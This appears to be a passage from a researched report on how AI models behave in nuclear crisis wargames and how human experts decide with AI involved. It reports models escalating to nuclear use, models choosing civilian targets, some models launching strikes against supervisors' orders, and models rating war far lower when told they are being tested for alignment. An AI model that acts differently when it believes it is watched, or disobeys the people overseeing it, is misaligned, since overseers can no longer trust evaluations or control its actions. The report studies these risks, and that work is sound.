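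The deadline games differed from the open-ended ones in their stories as well as their time limits, so time pressure may not explain why cautious models became aggressive in them. The open-ended scenarios were about keeping allies and about a rising power challenging a declining one. The deadline scenarios were a race for minerals, a military standoff, a plot to overthrow the government and an imminent nuclear attack. In the nuclear attack scenario, Payne told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive and that success required decisive nuclear action. The description of the plot mentioned the nuclear taboo only to add that "all options must be considered". A model that turns to nuclear weapons after reading such prompts may be responding to their hints rather than to the deadline. Payne concedes in a footnote that the design can't fully separate the two, but thinks the models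 behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that the deadline was the cause.

The race for minerals is the best evidence for Payne's view, because nobody's survival is at stake in it. GPT-5.2 still peaked at between 450 and 725 in its two deadline games of that scenario, compared with 125 to 450 in most of its open-ended games. Another footnote appears to come from a game of the same scenario that ran to turn 40, in which GPT-5.2's stated aim was to avoid "a spiral into actual nuclear employment". A single game proves little, but running every scenario both with and without a deadline would take few resources.

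Even if the deadline explains the escalation, the finding may not apply to real leaders, because nothing happens after a game's last turn. A player who is behind can gamble on a final nuclear strike without facing retaliation or having to govern a ruined country, while a leader facing a real ultimatum has to deal with the aftermath. The finding might carry over to software with a similarly short horizon, such as a planning tool told to win a campaign within 72 hours that gives no weight to what comes after.

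### The same models in other tests

A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and the company Scale AI tested eight models, including GPT-5.2. Each model read a short description of a situation and recommended one option from a list, rather than playing a game. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the options were to do nothing, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force or use nuclear force. Another 75 scenarios covered arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers put different real countries in the leader's position, varied the framing and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

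Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

The two studies' results differ partly because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted games in which something happened at least once. If a model chose nuclear use on 2 per cent of turns, independently each time, it would use nuclear weapons at least once in about 28 per cent of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's games. That is far above 2 per cent, but also far below the 64 to 86 per cent in Payne's table.

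One version of the benchmark added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and raising a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased GPT-5.2's share of nuclear threats and nuclear use by only about 4 percentage points. Alarming language alone therefore seems to have a modest effect on that model, at least when it answers a single question. That makes it a little more likely that the deadlines or the scoring mattered in Payne's games.

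An earlier paper by Payne, *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (2025), reports a result similar to the benchmark's. Payne gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4, a series of gambles with three options that were worth the same on average. Negotiating brought a small, guaranteed benefit. Matching the rival's move had an even chance of bringing twice as much, and escalating had a one in four chance of bringing four times as much. In roughly 965 decisions about military crises, the models escalated 13 times, but they took more risks when the description emphasised what they stood to lose. In one border dispute, they matched the rival's move 75 per cent of the time when facing a loss and 32 per cent when facing a gain. Twelve of the 13 escalations came from a French translation of that dispute, and none came from the English original.

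Language mattered even more in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, August 2026), a study that had nine models advise a country in the last round of a board game. Only that country has nuclear weapons, so launching them wins immediately and carries no risk. The instructions told each model that its leaders expected it to win, and they didn't mention civilians.

Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition. GPT-5.2 did so in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, even when its side was far ahead and would have won without launching. The Claude models launched less often, and the language of their instructions made a large difference. When its side was far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the sides were level, it launched in 93 per cent of English runs and 17 per cent of Japanese ones. When its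 side was losing badly, it launched almost every time in both languages.

Touchent then kept the instructions in English but told the model to reason in Japanese. The launch rate fell from 93 to 37 per cent, so the language of the reasoning seems to matter more than the language of the question. Touchent suggests that this is because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons dwells on the victims. That may be right, since the Japanese reasoning contained far more moral vocabulary, but no model mentioned Hiroshima or Nagasaki. Small changes of wording in English also had large effects. Telling Sonnet to think and write all its analysis in English raised its launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent.

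GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, which makes it possible to see how much the task matters.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend an option to a country, with no score | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Take territory from a nuclear-armed rival over many turns | Tactical level or above in 64% of games |
| Touchent | Win the last round against a rival that can't retaliate | Launch in 93 to 100% of runs |

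### One sentence about testing

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, September 2026) complicates all of these studies. Chupilkin asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to order a full-scale war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of high and low values for the chance of success, support at home, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model rated every scenario ten times, then ten more times with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start.

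The average score fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and it fell for all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score fell from 26.8 to almost zero. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the scores of 17 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect on the scores of 12. This shift seems to have happened because the models gave less weight to the chance of success and to support at home. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not reliably rise.

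This is a concern for anyone testing a model for military use, because the model may act more peacefully in the test than when officers use it. The sentence was unusually blunt, and a subtler hint might have less effect. But models can sometimes detect from the scenario alone that it is artificial, and nobody knows how much this explains the restraint in the benchmark or the recklessness in the board game.

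The scores without the extra sentence fit earlier results. Chupilkin's *The Prompt War* (2025) collected 64,000 answers from GPT-4o mini about five invasions modelled on recent wars. Support at home and the chance of victory each changed the score about twice as much as any of the costs, and civilian deaths changed it least.

### Why do the models escalate?

The models' behavior fit the incentives in each test quite well. In Payne's crisis games, the more forceful action always gained ground. Threats against cities also counted in full only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. In Touchent's board game, a launch always won. Escalation brought no more reward than negotiation in Payne's gambles, and none at all in the benchmark. In both, the models almost never chose the most extreme option. These studies differ in many other ways, so comparing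 them can't settle whether the incentives explain the results. A proper test would run one game several times and change only the scoring.

Incentives can't be the whole explanation, since models behaved differently under the same rules. In Payne's games, two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and finished by the seventh, while two copies of GPT-5.2 didn't reach it in 40 turns. Under Touchent's English instructions, when their side was level or ahead, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched and GPT-5.2 always did. How companies build and train each model must also contribute. Payne suspects that training on human ratings teaches restraint that gives way under enough pressure, but admits that people outside the companies can't prove this.

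In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda, who studies nuclear escalation at the Carnegie Endowment, and Andrew Reddie, a wargaming expert at the University of California, Berkeley, blame the texts that models learn from. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and very little has been published on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on rivals believing they would use them. Officials voice their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them.

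This is plausible, and Touchent's results in Japanese support the idea that a model's behaviour depends on which writing it draws on. But the models in the benchmark learned from much the same books and hardly ever recommended nuclear use. Probably the books supply the arguments for escalation, and the task determines whether a model uses them. Payne's instructions pushed the models towards escalation by mentioning "escalation control" and giving the two leaders personalities that recall Kennedy and Khrushchev.

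Calling the exercise a game may also make models less restrained. Touchent chose the board-game format because several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. In a game, a model may treat "launch" as a move with no victims, just as a person who would never hurt anyone captures pieces at chess. Rivera and colleagues instead told their models that the actions would have real consequences. Those models still escalated, though they were much less capable than today's.

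In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, both played by AI. They expected it to escalate as Rivera's and Payne's simulations had, but over several turns the two sides staged nuclear demonstrations and avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side tactical nuclear weapons to raise the stakes. They conclude that nobody yet knows where AI escalation comes from.

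### Instructions that reduce escalation

If wording can make a model more aggressive, other wording should be able to make it less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter tested this at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025). They reused Rivera's game with one small model, Mistral-7B, which they chose because it had little safety training and would be hard to restrain.

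Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter also changed the instructions. Each country already had to write down its private thoughts before acting, and they now told it to write about "de-escalation strategies to reduce risk". That cut the score by 57 per cent and ended nuclear actions. Telling it to weigh its aims against the danger of provoking others cut the score by 28 per cent, and adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut it by 8 per cent. Models apparently escalate less when they have to write their own reasons for caution than when they read someone else's.

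Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model and ten simulations per setting are too little evidence for that. They also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, and a country that gave in to every demand would get an excellent escalation score. GPT-5.2's open-ended games suggest that restraint can lead to defeat, since its rivals learned that they could push it without consequences and it lost every game against them.

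A low temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, but not necessarily safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most consistent model on escalation in the benchmark, but it also chose nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of answers. Models also don't always follow instructions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2025 study of 12 models by Xu and colleagues, in which some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

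Instructions can also push a model's advice toward either restraint or escalation. A nervous official could tell a model to look for ways to calm a crisis, and an ambitious one could tell it that the leadership expects to win. Whoever writes the instructions for a government's system therefore influences its advice, and the leaders who receive that advice may never see the instructions.

### Do these games teach anything about people?

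Panda and Reddie mainly object to calling such exercises wargames. They write that "large language models playing wargames provide data on large language models". A wargame is meant to show how people judge a situation when information is poor and an opponent is working against them, and models don't have people's careers, loyalties or fear of death. Its value lies in the players' reasons for their actions, which the organisers learn by questioning them afterwards.

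The objection is strongest against Payne's broader conclusions. Payne argues that the games cast doubt on the nuclear taboo, the norm against using nuclear weapons that has held since 1945, and on the theory that military power decides the outcome of disputes. We can't learn much about either from three models that escalated under a scoring system that rewarded escalation. Payne acknowledges that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, and hopes that once researchers know where models and people differ, they could use models to play out thousands of crises. Finding those differences would require people to play the same games. So far, the best-known comparison of models with human experts used a different scenario, without nuclear options.

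The objection is much weaker when the question is how AI will affect a crisis. If officials are going to ask models for advice, they need data on models. Panda and Reddie accept that the games are useful for studying the models, and they also see good uses for AI in preparing and analysing exercises with human players.

### From national leader to adviser

In the blog post *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne argues that the results matter because models are starting to support human strategists. The benchmark tests something closer to advising a leader than to playing one, and its most worrying result for an adviser is how inconsistent the models were. All five answers to the same question agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear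 use in some answers and something non-nuclear in others. An officer who asked once would get one of these answers, with a rationale attached, and couldn't know that the next attempt might contradict it. The obvious remedy is to ask many times and show leaders the whole range of answers.

The advice also depends on which country receives it. Averaged over the eight models, the share of nuclear threats and nuclear use was 31 per cent when the model advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias, because some countries really do threaten nuclear use earlier than others. It could still mislead an American planner who uses a model to predict what North Korea will do. If the model has the same tendency when making predictions, it would keep raising the possibility of nuclear use and push up the planner's estimate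 of the chance of an attack. That estimate matters more than any other when an ambiguous alarm comes in. This effect on predictions is a guess, because the benchmark tested only recommendations.

An AI adviser also shapes a decision through the options it leaves out. Kennedy ended the Cuban missile crisis partly by secretly promising to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. No model in Payne's games ever made that kind of concession. Models may be more flexible when they can write their own answers. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. Across all topics, they tended to use it to combine options or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. Tests with a fixed list of options may underestimate a model's willingness to compromise.

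Short tests can also miss what happens over a long crisis. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. All three models chose some civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid. Llama did so about 3.5 times per conflict and Gemini 0.9 times. The models also became willing to accept more civilian harm as the fighting went on, with Drinkall's average casualty measure rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These models are now old, but the pattern is worth checking in new ones because staff might consult the same system for weeks.

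A further problem is that a government that used one model everywhere would get advice with the same slant in every office. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which had eight models play out a dispute over Greenland, gives the example of an advisory system built entirely on GPT models. It also found that the developer's origin affected a model's behaviour, although the researchers did not complete all the games they had planned.

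Armed forces could check for most of these problems before a crisis by running the same scenarios with and without a deadline, in every language their staff and allies use, and with no hint to the model that it is being tested. They would also need to test the finished system, including its instructions and the documents it can search, because it may behave differently from the public model it is built on, as Jensen and colleagues warn.

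## How do human experts decide in a crisis when AI is involved?

Because an AI adviser affects a crisis only through the people who listen to it, researchers put officials, officers and other specialists into simulated crises and record what they decide. Players in these games have been reluctant to let software fire weapons on its own, and they have used nuclear weapons far less often than the chatbots did in Payne's games. But they have also trusted some new tools too much, and a few teams chose to automate nuclear retaliation.

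### The Taiwan game

The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, runs the game about a fictional crisis near Taiwan in which a carrier group's commander asks to switch on an untried AI defence system. The players act as deputies to the president's top security advisers. The president has given them three priorities, in order: protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis with China. They can recommend several orders at once, from firing on any Chinese vessel that comes close to holding fire at all costs. They must also say how much control to give the new system. It can choose a target and fire, choose a target and leave the firing to a person, or leave both to a person.

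The second half of the game begins with an accident that no team can prevent. After three days and hundreds of incidents, an American destroyer connected to the AI system opens fire on militia boats and causes heavy Chinese casualties. In the script, the president has switched on the system regardless of the team's advice. People in China treat the dead fishermen as heroes and demand that their government punish the United States, while American allies wait to see what Washington does. The players then choose a response from a list that includes diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations, special forces and invasion.

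The journalist Joshua Keating played a mirror image of this game in the autumn of 2025 and described it in Vox in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*. Political staffers and China specialists in Washington played the vice chairs of China's Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Their AI system had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. After a tense discussion, Keating's group decided to use it but to require a human order before it fired. A few days later in the game, it malfunctioned, opened fire on an American vessel and killed some people aboard. American politicians called for revenge, and Chinese intelligence indicated that Donald Trump was close to declaring an alliance with Taiwan and basing troops there. Every group had chosen the same human-in-the-loop setting and kept it however dangerous the crisis became.

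That should reassure anyone who expects experts to hand over control easily, but it comes from one session in which people in Washington guessed how Chinese leaders think. The game also can't show whether human approval prevents accidents, because the designers scripted the accident. In reality, a malfunction might bypass the approval step, or a person might approve a bad target because the software recommended it.

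For *Human vs. Machine*, Max Lamparth, Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues gave the American version to 214 experts in 48 teams, up from 107 experts in the study's first version in 2024. The researchers varied three details at random. Teams read that the AI system had judged threats correctly in either 70 to 85 per cent or 95 to 99 per cent of tests, and that crews had either thorough or only basic training. After the accident, China either condemned the Americans but called for calm, or claimed the seas around Taiwan as its own, while American intelligence reported that Xi Jinping had said in a secret speech that the time was ripe for reunification.

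China's behaviour affected what the teams did, but the system's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. The accuracy result is odd. If the system had to judge 300 encounters in those three days, it would get three wrong at 99 per cent accuracy and 90 wrong at 70 per cent. Some of the mistakes would be missed threats, and others would be harmless boats wrongly marked as targets. Supervision matters about as much. At 95 per cent accuracy the system would make 15 mistakes, and a person who caught nine out of ten would leave only one or two.

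Perhaps the players saw using the system as a matter of principle, so its test results didn't sway them. A simpler explanation is that 48 teams were too few to reveal an effect. With about 24 teams in each group, the share choosing a given order would have to differ by up to 28 percentage points before researchers could confidently rule out chance.

The effect of China's behaviour is easier to understand. Although the Americans had caused the deaths, their next step depended on how the Chinese reacted, which suggests that the injured side has a lot of influence over whether such a crisis grows. But the players received a fairly clear account of China's intentions, which real officials would have to work out for themselves.

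Teams that acted aggressively before the accident also acted aggressively afterwards 94 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for teams that had first chosen de-escalatory actions. These figures make the teams seem more warlike than they were, because Lamparth and colleagues counted almost every response to the accident as aggressive, including gathering intelligence and deterring further attacks. Only diplomacy and economic incentives counted as de-escalatory.

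### Could models take the experts' seats?

Expert games are slow and expensive, so replacing the players with models is attractive. Lamparth and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams playing the same game, 80 times for each set-up. They compared how often the models and the experts chose each of 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o, the newest model, on nine.

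Before the accident, all three models were more likely than the experts to choose holding fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI system choose targets while a person fired. After the accident, all three were more likely to increase weapons production.

The models' discussions were much less lifelike than their choices. Each simulated adviser typically made one short statement, and the advisers rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to discuss the options. Describing every player on a team as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change what the team decided.

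These models are long out of date, and Lamparth and colleagues expected later ones to hold better discussions. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that this would be enough, because even a model that could mirror human decisions wouldn't capture how weird people are. Early American military games offer some support for this view, since play became more "rational" but also involved more nuclear use when computer models replaced human players.

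### When an enemy can hack the nuclear command system

Schneider also ran an earlier game about the fear that an enemy has broken into the systems that control a country's nuclear weapons. AI-run cyber operations could make that fear more common. According to the Hoover Institution, Schneider developed the game with former colleagues at the US Naval War College as an alternative to surveys and interviews for studying rare catastrophes. The results come from 580 players in 115 teams, who took part online and in the United States, Argentina, Norway and Thailand. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports that 71 per cent of the players were American and about 16 per cent had nuclear expertise.

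Each team played the cabinet of a country called Our State, whose rival, Other State, is equally strong and has nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, Other State stirs up an uprising in a border region of Our State and declares that it now rules the region. In the second, Other State invades Our State, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had a tool for hacking Other State's nuclear command system (NC3), which would probably stop it from launching nuclear weapons for a time. Others learned that Other State had such a tool to use against them. A third group was in both situations, and a fourth was in neither.

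| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used its hacking tool, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking tool and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Hacking tool only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and in the second, no team that had only a weakness in its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) did so. Many theorists had expected teams that feared losing control of their weapons to be the most tempted to fire first. Among players whose teams had only the weakness, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second thought it led to nuclear restraint. One explained that they "thought NC3 might be compromised", so they couldn't count on their own weapons working.

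The hacking tool was more dangerous because it made teams bolder. Many combined it with air strikes or special forces raids on Other State's nuclear weapons. Of the 43 teams whose written plans for the second scenario included attacks on those weapons or their command systems, 39 included a cyberattack on NC3. Teams seemed to trust the tool more than they feared the weakness, although the organisers had described both in nearly identical words and with the same uncertainties. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without a tool still wrote one into their plans for the second scenario.

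Only eight or nine teams used nuclear weapons, so the gap between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be chance. The stronger evidence is that all of them had the hacking tool, which only about half of all teams had. If the tool made no difference, this would be about as likely as getting eight heads in eight coin tosses.

The weakness did lead some teams to take a different risk. They let lower-level commanders launch nuclear weapons, or planned to automate the launch, so that they could still retaliate. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons even if the only attack was a successful hack of the command system. Another planned to announce that every nuclear site could launch on its own after a nuclear attack or if the country lost the war. Real strategists have made similar proposals. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes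 a 2019 article in which two American academics argued that the United States should have its own "dead hand", run by AI, because leaders have less and less time to respond to an attack.

The game is evidence against the idea that a hacked nuclear network makes leaders rush to strike first. But the players learned of the weakness from an intelligence report, and the two scenarios together lasted about three hours. The game didn't test what leaders would do if a communications link failed and they had only minutes to decide whether an attack had begun. That would put them under more pressure to strike.

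Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with more connections and fewer central hubs, which would make attackers less confident that a hack would work. But Schneider writes in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) that while highly centralised networks can encourage deliberate nuclear escalation, complex and entangled ones make inadvertent escalation more likely. A government that adds connections to reduce the first risk could therefore increase the second.

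### Accepting the machine's answer

In the Lawfare podcast *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026), Keating asks what it means to have a human in the loop if all of that person's information comes from AI.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied automation bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail, then received a recommendation from either an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more knowledge tended to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among the best informed.

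In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier study who had been to university. Each person judged ten aircraft, with either seven or ten seconds for each. Some read that their adviser had been extensively tested, and others that testing was still under way.

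| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer, adviser fully tested | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Changed answer, AI adviser | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| Changed answer, human adviser | 11.1% | 6.1% |

The cadets changed their answers less often than the public did. They also paid attention to whether the adviser had proved reliable, which the public hardly did. Neither group treated AI very differently from a human analyst. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, possibly because of their training.

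The cadets' advantage may have a simpler cause, though. The public scored 52 per cent in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing between the two possible answers. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so some of the public's apparent automation bias may be common sense. The public also took the test in 2022, before ChatGPT, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues think the three-year gap matters little, but the cadets undoubtedly had more exposure to AI tools.

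The experiment may also understate automation bias in real operations. Its designers chose at random whether the advice was right, while armed forces would normally use a system that was right most of the time. Earlier research found that people make more errors from automation bias when a system is consistently accurate, because they stop checking it. An officer who has used a reliable system for months is therefore more likely to miss its mistakes than a cadet who has just started using it.

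Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now", but that the result suggests training could work. That seems fair, as long as the training teaches people when to trust a system and doesn't just make them suspicious. Kahn and colleagues recall that the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

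The evidence on nuclear warning is much thinner. *AI nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes a survey experiment modelled on Petrov's false alarm of 1983. Participants had early-warning information they could interpret for themselves, and an AI system told them that a nuclear attack was probably under way. The thesis found evidence of automation bias, though a survey can't reproduce the fear of being wrong about a nuclear war.

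### What games can show

The Hoover games lack some features people usually expect of a wargame. No opponent responds to the players, and the second scenario is the same whatever they decided in the first. The designers chose this so that teams would face identical situations and be easier to compare. As a result, the games show what people decide at two moments in a crisis, but not how two sides might escalate in response to each other.

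Many other wargames are less rigorous. League and Dawson write that most of the games they reviewed that claimed to be analytic, meaning designed like experiments, lacked adequate statistical tests or comparison groups. Small samples and uncontrolled variables are normal. Schneider's 115 teams are exceptional by this standard, but a game with 48 teams can still miss moderate effects, as the Taiwan results on accuracy show.

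A designer's small choices can also determine the result. League and Dawson ran a border crisis between AI players that stayed short of war, but it turned nuclear when they told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. People may be less suggestible than models, but they also follow instructions. In the Taiwan game, the president's priorities put avoiding escalation last, which probably affected what the teams recommended. In Schneider's nuclear game, the researchers deliberately made the hacking tool more powerful than a real one would probably be, reasoning that if it made no difference, a weaker one wouldn't either. But it did make a difference, so real leaders with less reliable tools might be more cautious than the players were.

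Players also know that nobody will die. It is hard to say whether this makes them more willing to gamble, because mistakes have no real consequences, or unusually restrained, because their colleagues are watching. Most weren't the people who would make such decisions, and nearly three-quarters of those in the nuclear game were American. An American's idea of how a Chinese leader thinks could be quite wrong, though it is still useful evidence of how Americans see China's leaders.

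Supporters of games answer that the alternatives are worse. There are no past cases to study, and survey respondents each give a quick reaction alone. A game lasts hours, and players have to argue with colleagues who have other responsibilities, which is closer to how governments decide. Players can also become absorbed. Thomas Schelling recalled that participants in his games began to see the crisis as "either real or as one that could be real".

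Without the players' written comments, it would be hard to tell why teams with a weakness in their nuclear command system showed restraint. They might have been calm or ignored the weakness, but the comments showed that many doubted whether their own weapons would work. Group decisions also bring out disagreement. One player in that game reported being "overruled and impeached as head of executive for pushing to use nuclear arsenal". A survey would have recorded that player's vote for nuclear war but not the colleagues' decision to stop it.

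Surveys and games can produce different results on the same question. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compares a survey experiment with an experimental wargame called SIGNAL, both of which tested whether "tailored" nuclear weapons, designed for specific limited uses, make conflicts more likely to escalate. The survey suggested they do, but the effect was weaker in the game. This doesn't prove the game was closer to reality. Still, findings about AI from surveys alone, including the Estonia experiments on automated nuclear threats, might look different if people had time to discuss their decisions.

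The larger gap is that each of these studies tested only part of the problem. In the Taiwan game, AI controlled weapons but didn't advise the players, and the nuclear game had no AI adviser either. The cadets had an AI adviser but no colleagues to argue with and no rival to worry about. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, came closer to combining these elements in a tabletop exercise on the risks of adding AI to nuclear command systems. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* describes the exercise as structured but not specifically experimental. An exercise like this can reveal risks the organisers hadn't thought of, but it can't measure how much AI changes people's decisions.

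The European Leadership Network urges governments and funders to pay for games that could measure this while there is still time to change policy. In a simple version, every team would get the same intelligence about a crisis, but only half would have an AI adviser. The adviser would be right about most things but wrong about one important point, and the organisers would see how many teams noticed.

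## Would hotlines and incident agreements work in an AI crisis?

When an AI system does something nobody ordered, the government responsible has to persuade its rival, before the rival acts, that it was a mistake. American and Soviet leaders had the same problem with nuclear weapons, and from 1963 they agreed on a hotline and rules to follow. Such steps are called confidence-building measures. They are usually voluntary, and rivals use them to share information or communicate to avoid misunderstanding. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel for AI, a line for telling a rival government about an accident or unexplained event.

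### What the Cold War agreements required

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours. The Soviet embassy gave its telegrams to a Western Union messenger. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024) quotes Ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin's recollection that his staff could only pray the man wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to build a direct link. Despite the legend of a red telephone, it carried typed text, so translators could work carefully and leaders had time to think. Each government promised to keep its end working and to deliver messages promptly to its head of government, but neither promised to send any.

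The Accidents Measures Agreement of September 1971 required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The same applied if either country's warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if either country found signs of interference with those systems or their communications. Each also had to announce tests of missiles that would fly beyond its territory towards the other.

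Two of these clauses would suit AI incidents well, although China never joined the agreement. One required a government to report an unexplained incident even before it knew the cause, which it would not know in the first hours after an AI agent acted outside its instructions. The other, on interference, would cover an agent found in a missile-warning network.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 dealt with harassment between warships and aircraft. Ships had to keep clear of the other side's formations and could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing vessels. Navies gave several days' notice of dangerous exercises, exchanged information about collisions through naval attachés and met every year to review complaints.

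### Did they help?

The hotline's most useful known message was sent during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, which Israel said it had mistaken for an Egyptian vessel. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft to the scene and used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why. Without that message, Moscow might have thought the United States was entering the war. Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved his fleet closer to the Syrian coast.

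Little public evidence exists on the 1971 agreement. One weakness is that each side decided for itself whether an event could create a risk of war. Soviet leaders apparently learned about the American false alarm of November 1979 from the press, and Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter to complain.

The 1972 agreement has the strongest record. By one widely cited American count, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year in the early 1980s. In October 1973, during another Arab–Israeli war, about 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the Mediterranean without firing on each other. The agreement did not stop deliberate confrontations, such as in February 1988, when Soviet ships rammed two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed. We also can't tell from the count how much of the drop came from the agreement and how much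 from the general thaw of the early 1970s, although incidents stayed low when relations worsened again.

Ruhl concedes that hotlines are hard to assess, because governments keep most crisis messages secret and nobody can rerun history without them.

### When nobody picks up

The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and a Direct Telephone Link between their defence ministries since 2008, but the record is poor. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the island of Hainan, Chinese officials didn't take the American ambassador's calls for hours. In 2021 Kurt Campbell, who ran Asia policy at the White House, complained that the lines rang endlessly in empty rooms. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, which summarises the *South China Morning Post*, reports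 that Beijing suspended the military line in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country in February 2023, Beijing refused Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart, saying Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

Some Chinese officials have compared crisis lines to a seat belt for a reckless driver. They think American ships and planes shouldn't be so close to China, and that a reliable line would make it safer for them to stay.

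The military line does seem to have worked once, in October 2020. American officials had learned that China's armed forces feared a surprise attack before the presidential election. According to Ruhl, General Mark Milley reportedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead of any attack. In that case, Washington was offering reassurance to a side that was afraid. In the plane and balloon incidents, it wanted answers from a government that had something to explain or was angry.

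The side at fault may also fail to use the hotline. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. The two armies had a working hotline, which their officers would use to agree a ceasefire in 2025. India didn't use it to warn Pakistan and took two days to admit the accident publicly. Pakistan chose to wait. This is probably the closest real case to an AI accident between nuclear powers, and it suggests that the weak point is a government's reluctance to admit an embarrassing mistake. An incident agreement can help by making such admissions routine.

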